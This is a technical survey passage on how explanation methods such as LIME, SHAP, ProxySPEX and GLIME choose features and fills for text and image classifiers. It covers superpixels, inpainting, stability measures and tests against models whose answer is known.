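*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five units in a text with 100 units. The paper's own method needs roughly a tenth as many. It uses the observation that when a large group of units matters, the same group with one unit removed usually matters too. This was true more than 80% of the time in tests on film reviews and image captions.

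ProxySPEX trains a set of decision trees to predict the language model's output on the altered texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. The trees find a large group of words easily if parts of it already have an effect, but they could miss words that matter only as a pair, like the two countries in the fraud example.

Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso fit on single units. They used between two and eight times $n\log_2 n$ altered texts for $n$ units. At that rate, a review of 256 words needs 4,096 to 16,384 runs, while a text divided into 64 sentences needs 768 to 3,072. The choice of unit can therefore affect the number of runs more than the choice of method does.

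| Method | Units | A unit that is off is | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen | sentences, then phrases or words | masked or replaced | one score per unit |
| TokenSHAP | tokens or longer strings | deleted | one score per unit |
| SPEX | words or sentences | masked | scores for units and groups |
| ProxySPEX | words or sentences | masked | scores for units and groups |

The surrogates that ProxySPEX produces are still too long to read. In tests on film reviews and image captions, they needed about 200 terms to match the full set of trees. Kang and colleagues also say that going through interactions by hand is slow and that better displays are needed. Showing only the strongest interactions raises the problem of choosing K again, now for groups of words instead of single words.

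## Images: superpixels as features

The smallest units of a photograph are pixels, which are not equivalent to words in a text. Changing a single pixel rarely changes a prediction, because the information in a picture lies mostly in the relationships among many pixels. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, give this as the reason explainers alter larger segments. A program therefore has to divide the picture into superpixels before LIME or KernelSHAP can hide parts of it, usually without any information about the model.

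### How a program draws superpixels

LIME divides images into superpixels with quickshift by default. Quickshift treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It estimates how crowded the space around each point is and links the point to its nearest neighbour in a more crowded spot. It then cuts the longest links, and each group of pixels still linked together is a superpixel. The user can adjust the weight of colour relative to position, but can't set the number of superpixels directly. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) got about 60 superpixels per image on average in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*

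The main alternative, SLIC, lets the user choose roughly how many superpixels to make. It spreads that many centres evenly over the picture, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. "Nearest" combines colour and position:

$$D^2=d_c^2+m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels, $S$ is the initial spacing of the centres, and $m$ sets how much position counts.

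Suppose the centres start 16 pixels apart. A pixel lies 4 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 20, and 12 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 5. If $m$ is 10, the squared distances to A and B are 406 and 81, so the pixel joins B. If $m$ is 40, they are 500 and 925, so it joins A. The choice of $m$, which has nothing to do with the classifier, can therefore change which feature a pixel belongs to.

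Both programs group neighbouring pixels of similar colour on the assumption that they belong together. Using these groups as features also assumes that the classifier treats each group as a unit, which neither program checks.

### Where colour is a poor guide

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) describes several kinds of image that quickshift divides badly. If branches partly cover a car, one superpixel may contain pieces of both, and the explanation cannot show which of them mattered. In an X-ray, neighbouring organs may differ only slightly in brightness, so a superpixel can include parts of two organs. Noise moves the boundaries, so two nearly identical images may have different superpixels, and their attributions then cannot be compared one superpixel at a time.

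Zebra stripes cause the opposite problem, because they can split one animal into many narrow patches of nearly uniform colour. By default, LIME fills a missing superpixel with its own average colour, which leaves a white stripe white and a black stripe black. Filling in the whole zebra this way would not change the picture much, so every stripe would get an attribution near zero.

Like the sepia tint, texture can run through a whole region, and an attribution for the region does not separate its texture from its shape. LIMEcraft addresses this by letting the user edit a region instead of removing it. Hryniewska and colleagues outlined a skin lesion that their classifier had labelled as a common mole (melanocytic nevus) with a probability of 54.79%. When they changed the lesion's colour, the classifier assigned a probability of 99.80% to a different class, benign keratosis-like lesions. Superpixel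 attributions could have shown that the lesion affected the prediction, but could not have identified its colour as a reason.

Enlarging the lesion also changed the label, making melanoma the most likely class at 52.86%. Removing the hairs lowered the probability of a mole to 33.54% and again made melanoma the most likely class. These results come from one picture and a classifier that is right in only 64.6% of cases, so they are weak evidence about skin-lesion models in general. The recoloured lesion may also look unlike any in the training data.

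Better settings can help somewhat. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several segmentation methods on biological images. Felzenszwalb's method beat quickshift, LIME's default, by about 33%, although its results varied a good deal. Tuning quickshift improved it by 36.55%, and compact watershed did best. The default settings seem to be a large part of the problem, at least for these images.

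### What a superpixel's coefficient measures

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME returns once the segmentation and the fill are fixed. LIME keeps each superpixel with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and makes 1,000 copies by default. As the number of copies grows, the coefficients settle on what they call the limit explanation. For a very wide kernel, the coefficient of superpixel $j$ is

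$$\beta_j=2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\bigr)$$

where $x$ is a randomly altered picture and $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is on. As with table columns, this equals the average output with the feature on minus the average with it off. About half of the other superpixels are missing in both averages.

They tested the formula on models whose correct explanation is fairly clear. The simplest is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. Suppose "off" means black. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape crosses $p$ superpixels, the detector works only when all of them are on, and each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. The table adds the Shapley values and the surrogate's R², both for on/off combinations with equal weight:

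| Superpixels that the shape crosses | LIME coefficient of each | Shapley value of each | Surrogate's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.03 |

Garreau and Mardaoui find these results reassuring, since LIME gives credit only to superpixels that contain part of the shape and divides it evenly among them. The size of the coefficients is more worrying. Each superpixel's coefficient halves when even a small part of the shape falls into a second superpixel, and with eight superpixels the coefficients add up to only 0.06. An unrelated patch with an effect of 0.02 would then rank above every piece of the shape. Real networks usually respond to parts of an object as well as to the whole, so their coefficients probably shrink more slowly.

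For a linear model, the kernel width has no effect, as with tables. The coefficient of superpixel $J_j$ is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)$$

where $\lambda_u$ is the weight of pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is its original value, and $\bar\xi_u$ is its value after removal. Take a patch of three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, each with a weight of 2. If the fill is black, the coefficient is 3.0. If it is the patch's average brightness, 0.5, the differences are −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, and the coefficient is exactly zero. With its default fill, LIME therefore cannot detect that a model relies on the average brightness or colour of a patch.

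The linear case also connects LIME to integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the model's gradients. It multiplies each pixel's change from a reference image by the model's average sensitivity to that pixel along a straight path between the two images. If the model is smooth, adding up these values over a superpixel gives roughly LIME's coefficient:

$$\beta_j\approx\sum_{u\in J_j}(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl((1-\alpha)\xi+\alpha\bar\xi\bigr)}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha$$

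Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five superpixels with the largest positive values under each method, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than the ImageNet photographs.

| Model | Images | Jaccard index of the two top-five lists |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
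| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

A random list would score about 0.05. An index of 0.35 means the lists share between two and three of their five superpixels. The gradient method needs 20 gradient calculations, while LIME runs the model 1,000 times. It can therefore replace LIME with less computation for simple networks, but it is only a rough substitute for large ones. It doesn't work for a random forest, because the forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is right, because both use the same superpixels and replacement image.

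### A fill that hides too little

Sokol and Flach show how much the fill colour can matter, using what seems to be the photograph of an Eskimo dog described earlier. The network gave this class a probability of 83% for the whole picture. When all segments but one were covered in their average colours, the probability was still 77%, but when they were covered in black, it was 9%.

The average colours left much of the dog recognisable. Uncovering a second patch may have raised the probability so little in the earlier test because the fill had not really hidden that patch.

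Sokol and Flach then tested eight fills on 100 ImageNet photographs with the Inception v3 network. Six were fixed colours (black, white, red, green, blue and pink), one was a random colour for each segment, and one was the segment's own average colour. They used SLIC to divide each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments. For every possible number of hidden segments, they drew 20 random patterns and measured the squared change in the probability of the original top class.

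The first seven fills had similar effects. Filling with the average colour changed the probability less than any of them, and the gap widened with the number of segments.

Filling a segment with its average colour removes only the differences inside that segment, so the fill removes less as segments get smaller. If a picture's brightness rises evenly from left to right and the picture is cut into $k$ vertical strips of equal width, filling each strip with its average removes only $1/k^2$ of the variance in brightness. That is 4% for five strips and 0.06% for 40. If every pixel were its own segment, the fill would change nothing. Sokol and Flach point out that out-of-focus backgrounds are also hard to remove this way because their colour is already nearly uniform.

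They conclude that users should avoid the average colour as a fill. However, their measure counts any change in the probability as lost information, so a fill that confuses the network would also score well.

### Solid colours can mislead the network

Solid colours seem to confuse some networks. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and gave the altered photographs to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As more squares turned black, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, most predictions had little to do with what remained visible. Predictions also changed quickly when the squares covered the least noticeable parts of the picture.

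A classifier might reasonably label a picture full of black squares a crossword, so blanking out parts of an image can give a poor explanation of the original prediction. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a freight car, which a network recognised with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391. Greying out patches of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Someone who took these numbers at face value would conclude that the background mattered more than the car.

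Agarwal and Nguyen also looked at 100,000 greyed copies from LIME runs on 200 photographs. The network assigned 20.5% of them to three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a kind of mushroom. If almost every copy gets a probability near zero whichever patches are missing, the regression has little variation to fit, and its coefficients depend mainly on which copies the software happened to draw.

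Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The lists were hardly more similar than random lists would be. This result is compatible with Sokol and Flach's finding that fixed colours have similar effects, since two colours can lower the probability by the same amount on average while making different patches look important. Some of the disagreement may also be sampling noise, because 1,000 copies are not many for a grid of 196 patches.

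### Blurring and inpainting

Blurring a region avoids sharp artificial edges but often leaves enough information to recognise the object. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 photographs, the network's average confidence in the original class was still 0.32. Jain and colleagues could roughly identify completely blurred pictures by eye. In their tests, blurring still disturbed ResNet-50, though less than solid colours did.

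Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. It is the image version of conditional removal, because the new pixels have to fit the ones that remain. Agarwal and Nguyen built an inpainter into LIME and called the result LIME-G. They first compared it with other fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. A separate program found the outline of each bird, and they replaced everything inside it:

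| What replaced the bird | Photographs that Inception v3 still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| a blurred version | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| inpainted background | 8.9% |
| random noise | 4.4% |

With 1,000 possible classes, an accuracy of 13.3% is far above chance for a photograph with no bird in it. The outline probably helped, because the grey area had exactly the shape of the bird. An accurate segment can therefore make a solid fill less effective. The 8.9% for inpainting may include some legitimate successes, since the surroundings are also evidence of which birds live there. Noise produced the lowest accuracy but is not necessarily the best fill, because it can also mislead a network.

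LIME-G was moderately better than LIME. When Agarwal and Nguyen used both to locate the main object in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 26.55% for LIME-G and 28.05% for LIME. When they deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, the average probability of the original class was 0.117 for LIME-G and 0.136 for LIME, where lower is better. LIME-G also gave more consistent results when they changed only the random seed, and its advantage was larger with 150 superpixels than with 50. But LIME was often more consistent for photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

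Inpainting is also slow. The inpainter took 0.2 seconds per picture on a graphics card and 1.5 seconds on ordinary processors, so 1,000 copies would take over three minutes on the card and 25 minutes on the processors.

A more serious objection is that an inpainter can restore the evidence it was supposed to remove. When a gap covered only part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car. Suppose a network recognises cars by their wheels and gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a car. Covering one wheel with grey lowers this to 0.50, so the wheel's score is 0.40. An inpainter may draw a new wheel if the other one is still visible. If the probability falls only to 0.88 as a result, the wheel's score is 0.02.

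As with correlated columns, the 0.02 correctly measures what the wheel adds to the rest of the picture, but it misleads readers about whether the network uses wheels.

The inpainter can also add evidence where there was none. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave it only a bird and had it fill in the background, it painted feathers and beaks into the surroundings. They therefore prefer to remove the object and keep the background, which is the task the inpainter was trained for. LIME can't do this consistently because it hides about half of the superpixels at random, so the inpainter often receives fragments of an object and has to predict the rest.

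### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

Some networks don't need a fill for removed regions. A vision transformer divides a picture into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a token that includes its position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so an explainer can delete the tokens for a region, much as it deletes words from a text.

Jain and colleagues found that missing squares affected a small vision transformer far less than ResNet-50. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or changed to a related class. They also removed people from 21,634 photographs, by deleting tokens for the transformer and blacking out the people for a ResNet-50, and checked which other objects the networks still recognised. The transformer's predictions for those objects changed less than the ResNet-50's.

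LIME explanations of the transformer don't depend on a fill colour because none is used. This makes them consistent by construction, but not necessarily accurate. A better sign of accuracy is that removing the patches LIME ranked highest changed the transformer's predictions faster than removing random patches or patches chosen from an explanation of another network. For ResNet-50, removing random patches changed the predictions about as fast as removing those LIME ranked highest.

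Part of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of deleting tokens, the transformer was still less affected than ResNet-50, although deleting tokens affected it even less.

The method has several limits:

- The explainer needs access to the inside of the network, so the network is no longer a black box.
- Superpixels do not line up with the squares. Jain and colleagues delete every token that a hidden superpixel touches, which removes more of the picture than the feature covers.
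- The remaining tokens keep their positions, so a gap in the shape of a bird is still a gap in the shape of a bird. In principle, the network could use this.

Developers of convolutional networks can instead retrain them on pictures with missing squares. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares missing, it became much less sensitive to black patches. But as with language models, an auditor who retrains the network is no longer explaining the original one.

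### Better regions

With LIMEcraft, the user draws regions by hand or loads prepared outlines, such as a doctor's outlines of lung lesions. The software then divides the areas inside and outside each outline into superpixels separately, so no superpixel crosses an outline. This method suits a doctor who wants to know whether a classifier used a particular lesion, but it takes time for each image, and the user has to know in advance which outlines matter.

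*Beyond Pixels* (2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which draws the regions automatically using Segment Anything, a large neural network trained to find objects in many kinds of image. DSEG-LIME arranges the segments in a hierarchy, so a car might be one segment at the top level, with its wheels and windows below it. The surrogate model uses only the segments, as with SLIC, so better outlines do not solve the problems with the fill or with interactions between segments.

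SLICE, another variant of LIME, instead removes unreliable superpixels after segmentation by filtering out those whose coefficients have an unstable sign. Suppose a superpixel has a true coefficient of 0.01 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The estimate will be negative in about 31% of runs, so the superpixel would appear as evidence for the class in some runs and against it in others. With the same standard error, a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.10 would almost never change sign. The filter makes the picture easier to trust, but a coefficient with a stable sign can still be misleading because of a bad fill.

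The hard edges between superpixels are also artificial, since two neighbouring pixels on different sides of an edge can get very different scores. Pihlgren and Främling avoid this by fading each patch out towards its border. They score each pixel by the average attribution of the patches that cover it, weighted by how strongly each patch covers it. A pixel halfway between patches with attributions of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.4. These scores did better on average than giving every pixel in a patch the same score.

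They tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and formula on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, using nearly a billion model runs. On their measure, an explanation scores well if the prediction holds when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed but weakens sharply when the highest-ranked ones are. The scores below are for randomly drawn copies, averaged over the other settings. RISE, a simpler method, scores a patch by the model's average output when that patch is visible.

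| Altered copies | LIME's formula | SHAP's formula | RISE's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula matters little and the segmentation matters a good deal. This is reasonable when there are enough copies, but the first row has too few. With 49 patches and an intercept, a regression has 50 unknowns, so it can fit 50 copies almost perfectly and learn mostly chance patterns in the sample. The test also removes pixels by painting them in the picture's average colour, so the same doubts about fills apply to the test and to the explanations it evaluates.

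### Scanned documents

Superpixels can suit scanned documents badly. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned pages into 16 types. They compared ordinary superpixels with plain grids and with boxes around text found by a text-recognition program. They tested all three on invoices, budgets and forms, and filled hidden regions with black.

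In the table, consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs. Insertion is the average probability of the class as regions are added to a blank image, most important first. Deletion is the average probability as regions are removed from the image in the same order. A good explanation has high insertion and low deletion.

| Features | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
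| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one feature | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores, which suggests that they suit this classifier. The consistency scores are weaker evidence for using meaningful regions, because the most consistent features are the sixteen squares of a grid drawn without regard to the text, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes makes them less consistent than SLIC. Consistency seems to depend more on how few features there are than on whether they are meaningful.

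In the fifth row, letting LIME hide the rest of the page as one more feature lowers the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. The good result for text boxes may depend partly on leaving the background alone, since a page with a black background is probably very unlike the pages the classifier was trained on.

The text boxes also revealed a shortcut, the identification codes that appear on many pages in the dataset and differ between document types. Earlier studies cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that such codes affect 25% to 50% of predictions and that covering them lowers accuracy. In a sample of 60 pages, the explanation with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. The explanation with SLIC ranked it in the top five on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, low enough for an analyst to miss it.

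This comparison favours text boxes, because it includes only pages on which they had ranked the code first. It doesn't show how often SLIC might have found a code that the text boxes missed. But the difference is large, and the earlier studies make it likely that the classifier used many of these codes.

Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC hides the codes by merging them with the background. Merging alone should not hide a code, since switching off a patch that contains the whole code still removes it. Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector suggests another cause. If a code crosses several superpixels and the classifier needs all of it, each piece gets much less credit. SLIC's low R² also suggests its coefficients are fairly noisy.

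### Do segments that look right match what the model uses?

Regions that people recognise make an explanation easier to read, but they are not necessarily the units the network uses. In the document study, the regions were close to those units because each code had its own box. A program designed to detect larger objects might have marked the whole page as one segment.

A network may also use properties that no list of objects contains, such as texture or relative position. Jain and colleagues cite research showing that networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture. If such a network recognises a cat by its fur, an explanation with object segments would highlight the whole cat, and a reader might conclude that the network had recognised its shape. Changing the fur while keeping the outline, as LIMEcraft's colour edits do for skin lesions, would be a better test of which one the network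 uses. Similarly, if a network recognises "phone call" from a phone held against an ear, hiding either object shows that the object mattered, but not that the network needs both in a certain position.

One practical check is to explain the same picture with coarse and fine segments. If a network relies on a small watermark in the sky, coarse segments might give the whole sky an attribution of 0.40, which a reader could take to mean that the network associates the class with the outdoors. If the sky is then divided into ten pieces and one piece gets the whole 0.40, the feature is clearly smaller than the sky. If each piece gets 0.04, the network probably uses something spread across the sky, such as its colour. If all ten pieces get almost nothing, the network may need several of them together, as the shape detector did. A hierarchy of segments like DSEG-LIME's suits this check, although each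 level needs its own altered copies of the picture.

### Pictures with a question

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and usually answers in words. As with other language models, the user has to turn the answer into a number. The user must also decide whether the features should include the words of the question.

Suppose a model answers "yellow" to the question "What colour is the banana?" with a probability of 0.95. Greying out the banana in the image lowers this to 0.90. Removing only the word "banana" from the question lowers it to 0.50, and doing both lowers it to 0.10.

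| Features in the explanation | Banana in the picture | "Banana" in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of the picture only | 0.05 | not included |
| Regions and words (Shapley values) | 0.225 | 0.625 |

The first explanation suggests that the banana hardly mattered. This is correct as long as the question stays the same, because the model can predict the colour from the word. The second explanation shows that the answer came mostly from the wording of the question. Someone who wants to know whether the model used the picture therefore needs to include words among the features, even if the question seems to be only about the picture.

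A classifier can only choose from a fixed list of classes, but a vision-language model may describe the grey rectangle that hides an object. The probability of the original answer would then fall for a reason unrelated to the object. Many of these models divide pictures into patches, as vision transformers do, so anyone with access to the model may do better to delete tokens instead. Users who can only send pictures and read answers still have to choose a fill.

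## Testing whether the named features are the right ones

Units, removal rule and list length affect which features an explanation names, so users need a way to check the result. They might check whether the surrogate fits the model's outputs, whether repeated runs agree, whether the model used the named feature, or whether readers draw a true conclusion. People easily mistake evidence of one of these properties for evidence of another.

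### Four properties that can come apart

Suppose an X-ray classifier gives a cancer probability of 0.9 to any picture with a hospital's stamp in the top-left corner and 0.1 to all others. Every stamped picture in the data also has a grey border, which the classifier ignores. The explanation can name only one feature.

If the altered copies always lose the stamp and the border together, a surrogate with a weight of 0.8 on either feature reproduces the outputs perfectly. Software will name the border in about half of the runs if it breaks the tie at random, and every time if it breaks the tie alphabetically.

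If the copies lose the stamp and the border separately, every run attributes the prediction to the corner patch that contains the stamp. This is correct, but a doctor who sees a highlighted corner may still conclude that the classifier found a tumour near the top of the lung.

| Set-up | Surrogate fits | Runs agree | Classifier uses the named feature | Reader's conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
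| Removed together, random tie-break | yes | no | in half of the runs | depends on the run |
| Removed together, alphabetical tie-break | yes | yes | no | no |
| Removed separately | yes | yes | yes | not necessarily |

### Measuring fit

LIME reports fit as a weighted R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\pi_i(y_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i\pi_i(y_i-\bar y)^2},\qquad \bar y=\frac{\sum_i\pi_iy_i}{\sum_i\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's output for altered copy $i$, $g_i$ is the surrogate's output, and $\pi_i$ is the copy's weight. A value of 1 means the surrogate matches the model perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every copy the same average output. In the spam example, the two sums are 0.0150 and 0.2625, which gives 0.94.

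Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of fit and using it to choose between kinds of surrogate. A low estimate is a useful warning, as it was for "not bad", but a high one is weaker evidence because it measures fit only on the copies the software sampled.

R² also depends on the kernel width. For the spam message, it is 0.92 when all eight copies count equally and almost 1 when the kernel is very narrow. A very narrow kernel puts almost all the weight on the full message and the three copies with one word missing, and a surrogate with an intercept and three coefficients can match those four outputs exactly, whatever they are. "Free" and "prize" still interact, but the copies that show this have almost no weight.

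### Measuring agreement between runs

S-LIME's inventors measured stability with the Jaccard index, and so do Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*. They explain the same image with ten random seeds, take the $K$ superpixels with the largest coefficients in each run, and average the index over all pairs of runs:

$$J_K=\frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|A_i\cap A_j|}{|A_i\cup A_j|}$$

$A_i$ is the list from run $i$, and ten runs make 45 pairs.

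The index is hard to interpret without knowing how many features there are. Two lists of 20 that share 11 features score about 0.4, but if the image has only 40 superpixels, two random lists of 20 would share about 10 and score about 0.33. The index also doesn't depend on the order of features within the list. A program that always named the same 20 superpixels without running the classifier would score 1.

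### Why a narrow kernel leaves few effective copies

Narrowing the kernel brings the explanation closer to the effect of small changes to the input. It also reduces the number of copies that influence the fit. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\pi_i^2}$$

This is the number of copies if all the weights are equal, and close to 1 if one copy has nearly all the weight.

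Suppose an image has 20 superpixels and LIME draws 1,000 copies, keeping each superpixel with a probability of one half. Leaving out the unaltered image, the effective sample sizes are roughly as follows:

| Distance | Kernel width | Effective copies |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.25 | usually 5 or fewer |
| Euclidean | 1 | a few dozen |
| Euclidean | 2 | 740 |
| Euclidean | 5 | 990 |
| Cosine (the software's default) | 0.25 | 890 |

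Five copies are too few to estimate 20 regression coefficients reliably. A wide kernel makes the coefficients more stable, but they then describe an average over pictures that have lost about half of their superpixels. They can differ in sign from the local effect, as with the word "came". Knab and colleagues treat locality, fidelity and stability as separate problems of LIME, but warn that solving one can affect the others.

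### GLIME's diagnosis

Tan and colleagues trace much of LIME's instability to these small weights. With Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, a copy of a 20-superpixel image missing half its superpixels gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a copy missing only one gets about $10^{-7}$, and a run of 1,000 copies has only about a 2% chance of including any with at most one missing.

LIME's ridge penalty then dominates the fit. For a single feature with a true effect of 0.40 and a penalty strength of 1, the estimated coefficient is

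$$\hat\beta=0.40\cdot\frac{W}{W+1}$$

where $W$ is the total weight of the copies in which the feature is on. If $W$ is 100, the estimate is 0.396. If $W$ is 0.001, it is 0.0004, much like the vanishing coefficients in tables.

Tan and colleagues tested this on one photograph from each of 100 ImageNet classes, using ResNet18. At a width of 0.25, LIME's lists of the top 20 superpixels had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. Results for a small vision transformer were similar.

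The penalty is probably not the main cause of the instability. Removing it made LIME only slightly more stable, while giving all copies equal weight helped much more. A penalty that shrank every coefficient by the same factor would leave their order unchanged, but a few random copies can easily change that order.

These results do not describe LIME's usual behaviour on images. Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues' paper specifies for images, but LIME's software uses cosine distance by default. At the same width, cosine distance reduces the weights far less.

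GLIME replaces weighting with a different way of drawing copies. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each superpixel with the probability

$$P(\text{on})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives every copy the same weight. With enough copies and a suitably scaled penalty, this has the same solution as LIME, but it does not waste most of the copies. GLIME-Gauss instead adds normally distributed noise to the input, so it needs no replacement colour.

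The table shows the Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels with 1,024 copies. ALIME is an earlier variant of LIME that measures distances with a neural network.

| Kernel width | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss | ALIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 |

The 0.998 is suspicious. Under the formula, a superpixel has about a one in nine million chance of being removed at a width of 0.25. An image with 60 superpixels would lose one in only about one copy in 150,000, so nearly every run would consist of 1,024 unaltered images. If the software follows the formula, the runs may agree because they contain no information about which superpixels matter. The 0.772 at a width of 0.5 is more meaningful because each copy of a 60-superpixel image would lose about one superpixel on average.

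The bottom row is more relevant to most LIME users. At a width of 5, GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel about half the time, which is almost the same as LIME with equal weights. An index of 0.661 means two lists of 20 share about 16 superpixels.

Tan and colleagues also claim that GLIME converges exponentially faster than LIME. They base this partly on formulas for how many copies are enough for each method to converge, which give a far larger number for LIME. But either method may need far fewer copies than its formula gives, so comparing the formulas does not prove the claim. The paper's main text and appendix also give different formulas for LIME.

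GLIME-Gauss is stable at every width, but it estimates how the output responds to small changes in the input values, whereas LIME estimates what happens when a patch is removed. A network's output might hardly change when slight noise is added to a dog's head, even if the network can't recognise the dog without the head.

### Models with a known answer

Fit and stability don't show whether the model used the named feature. To test that, researchers need a model whose important features they already know.

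Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. They then used LIME to pick ten words. On average, it found more than 90% of the words the models used. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

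This is good evidence that LIME works when its features match the model's inputs. These models received individual words without word order, so the test did not cover context, embeddings or superpixels.

Explanations of a neural network are harder to test because researchers do not know in advance what the network will learn. They can plant a feature in the training data, such as a watermark on all the cancer images, but the network may ignore it and recognise cancer in some other way. An explanation that does not mention the watermark would then be correct.

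In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues (not the S-LIME team) change the labels so that they can tell when a classifier uses a watermark. For two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the watermark is right at most $\max(r,1-r)$ of the time on average, so one that does better must use it.

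With $r=0.5$, the original picture contains no information about the new label. A classifier that ignored the watermark would have less than a 1 in $10^{40}$ chance of labelling 95% of 200 test pictures correctly.

They measure how much of an explanation's total attribution falls inside the altered region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The region must include every place where an alteration might appear, because if one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty space at the top.

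Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each bird species and trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar species with random labels. The planted alterations were blurring, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise and a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so the correct score for their explanations was close to 100%.

None of the five methods tested, which included LIME and SHAP, consistently reached this score. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP gave that region 69% of its attribution on average, compared with the 40% expected at random. The methods also detected some alterations better than others.

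Part of the shortfall may come from the features. Suppose a watermark fills a quarter of one superpixel, and LIME correctly gives that superpixel all the credit. If the credit is spread evenly over its pixels, only 25% falls on the watermark, and no other attribution for those superpixels could score higher. LIME could also miss a hue shift, because by default it fills a superpixel with its average colour, which keeps the new hue.

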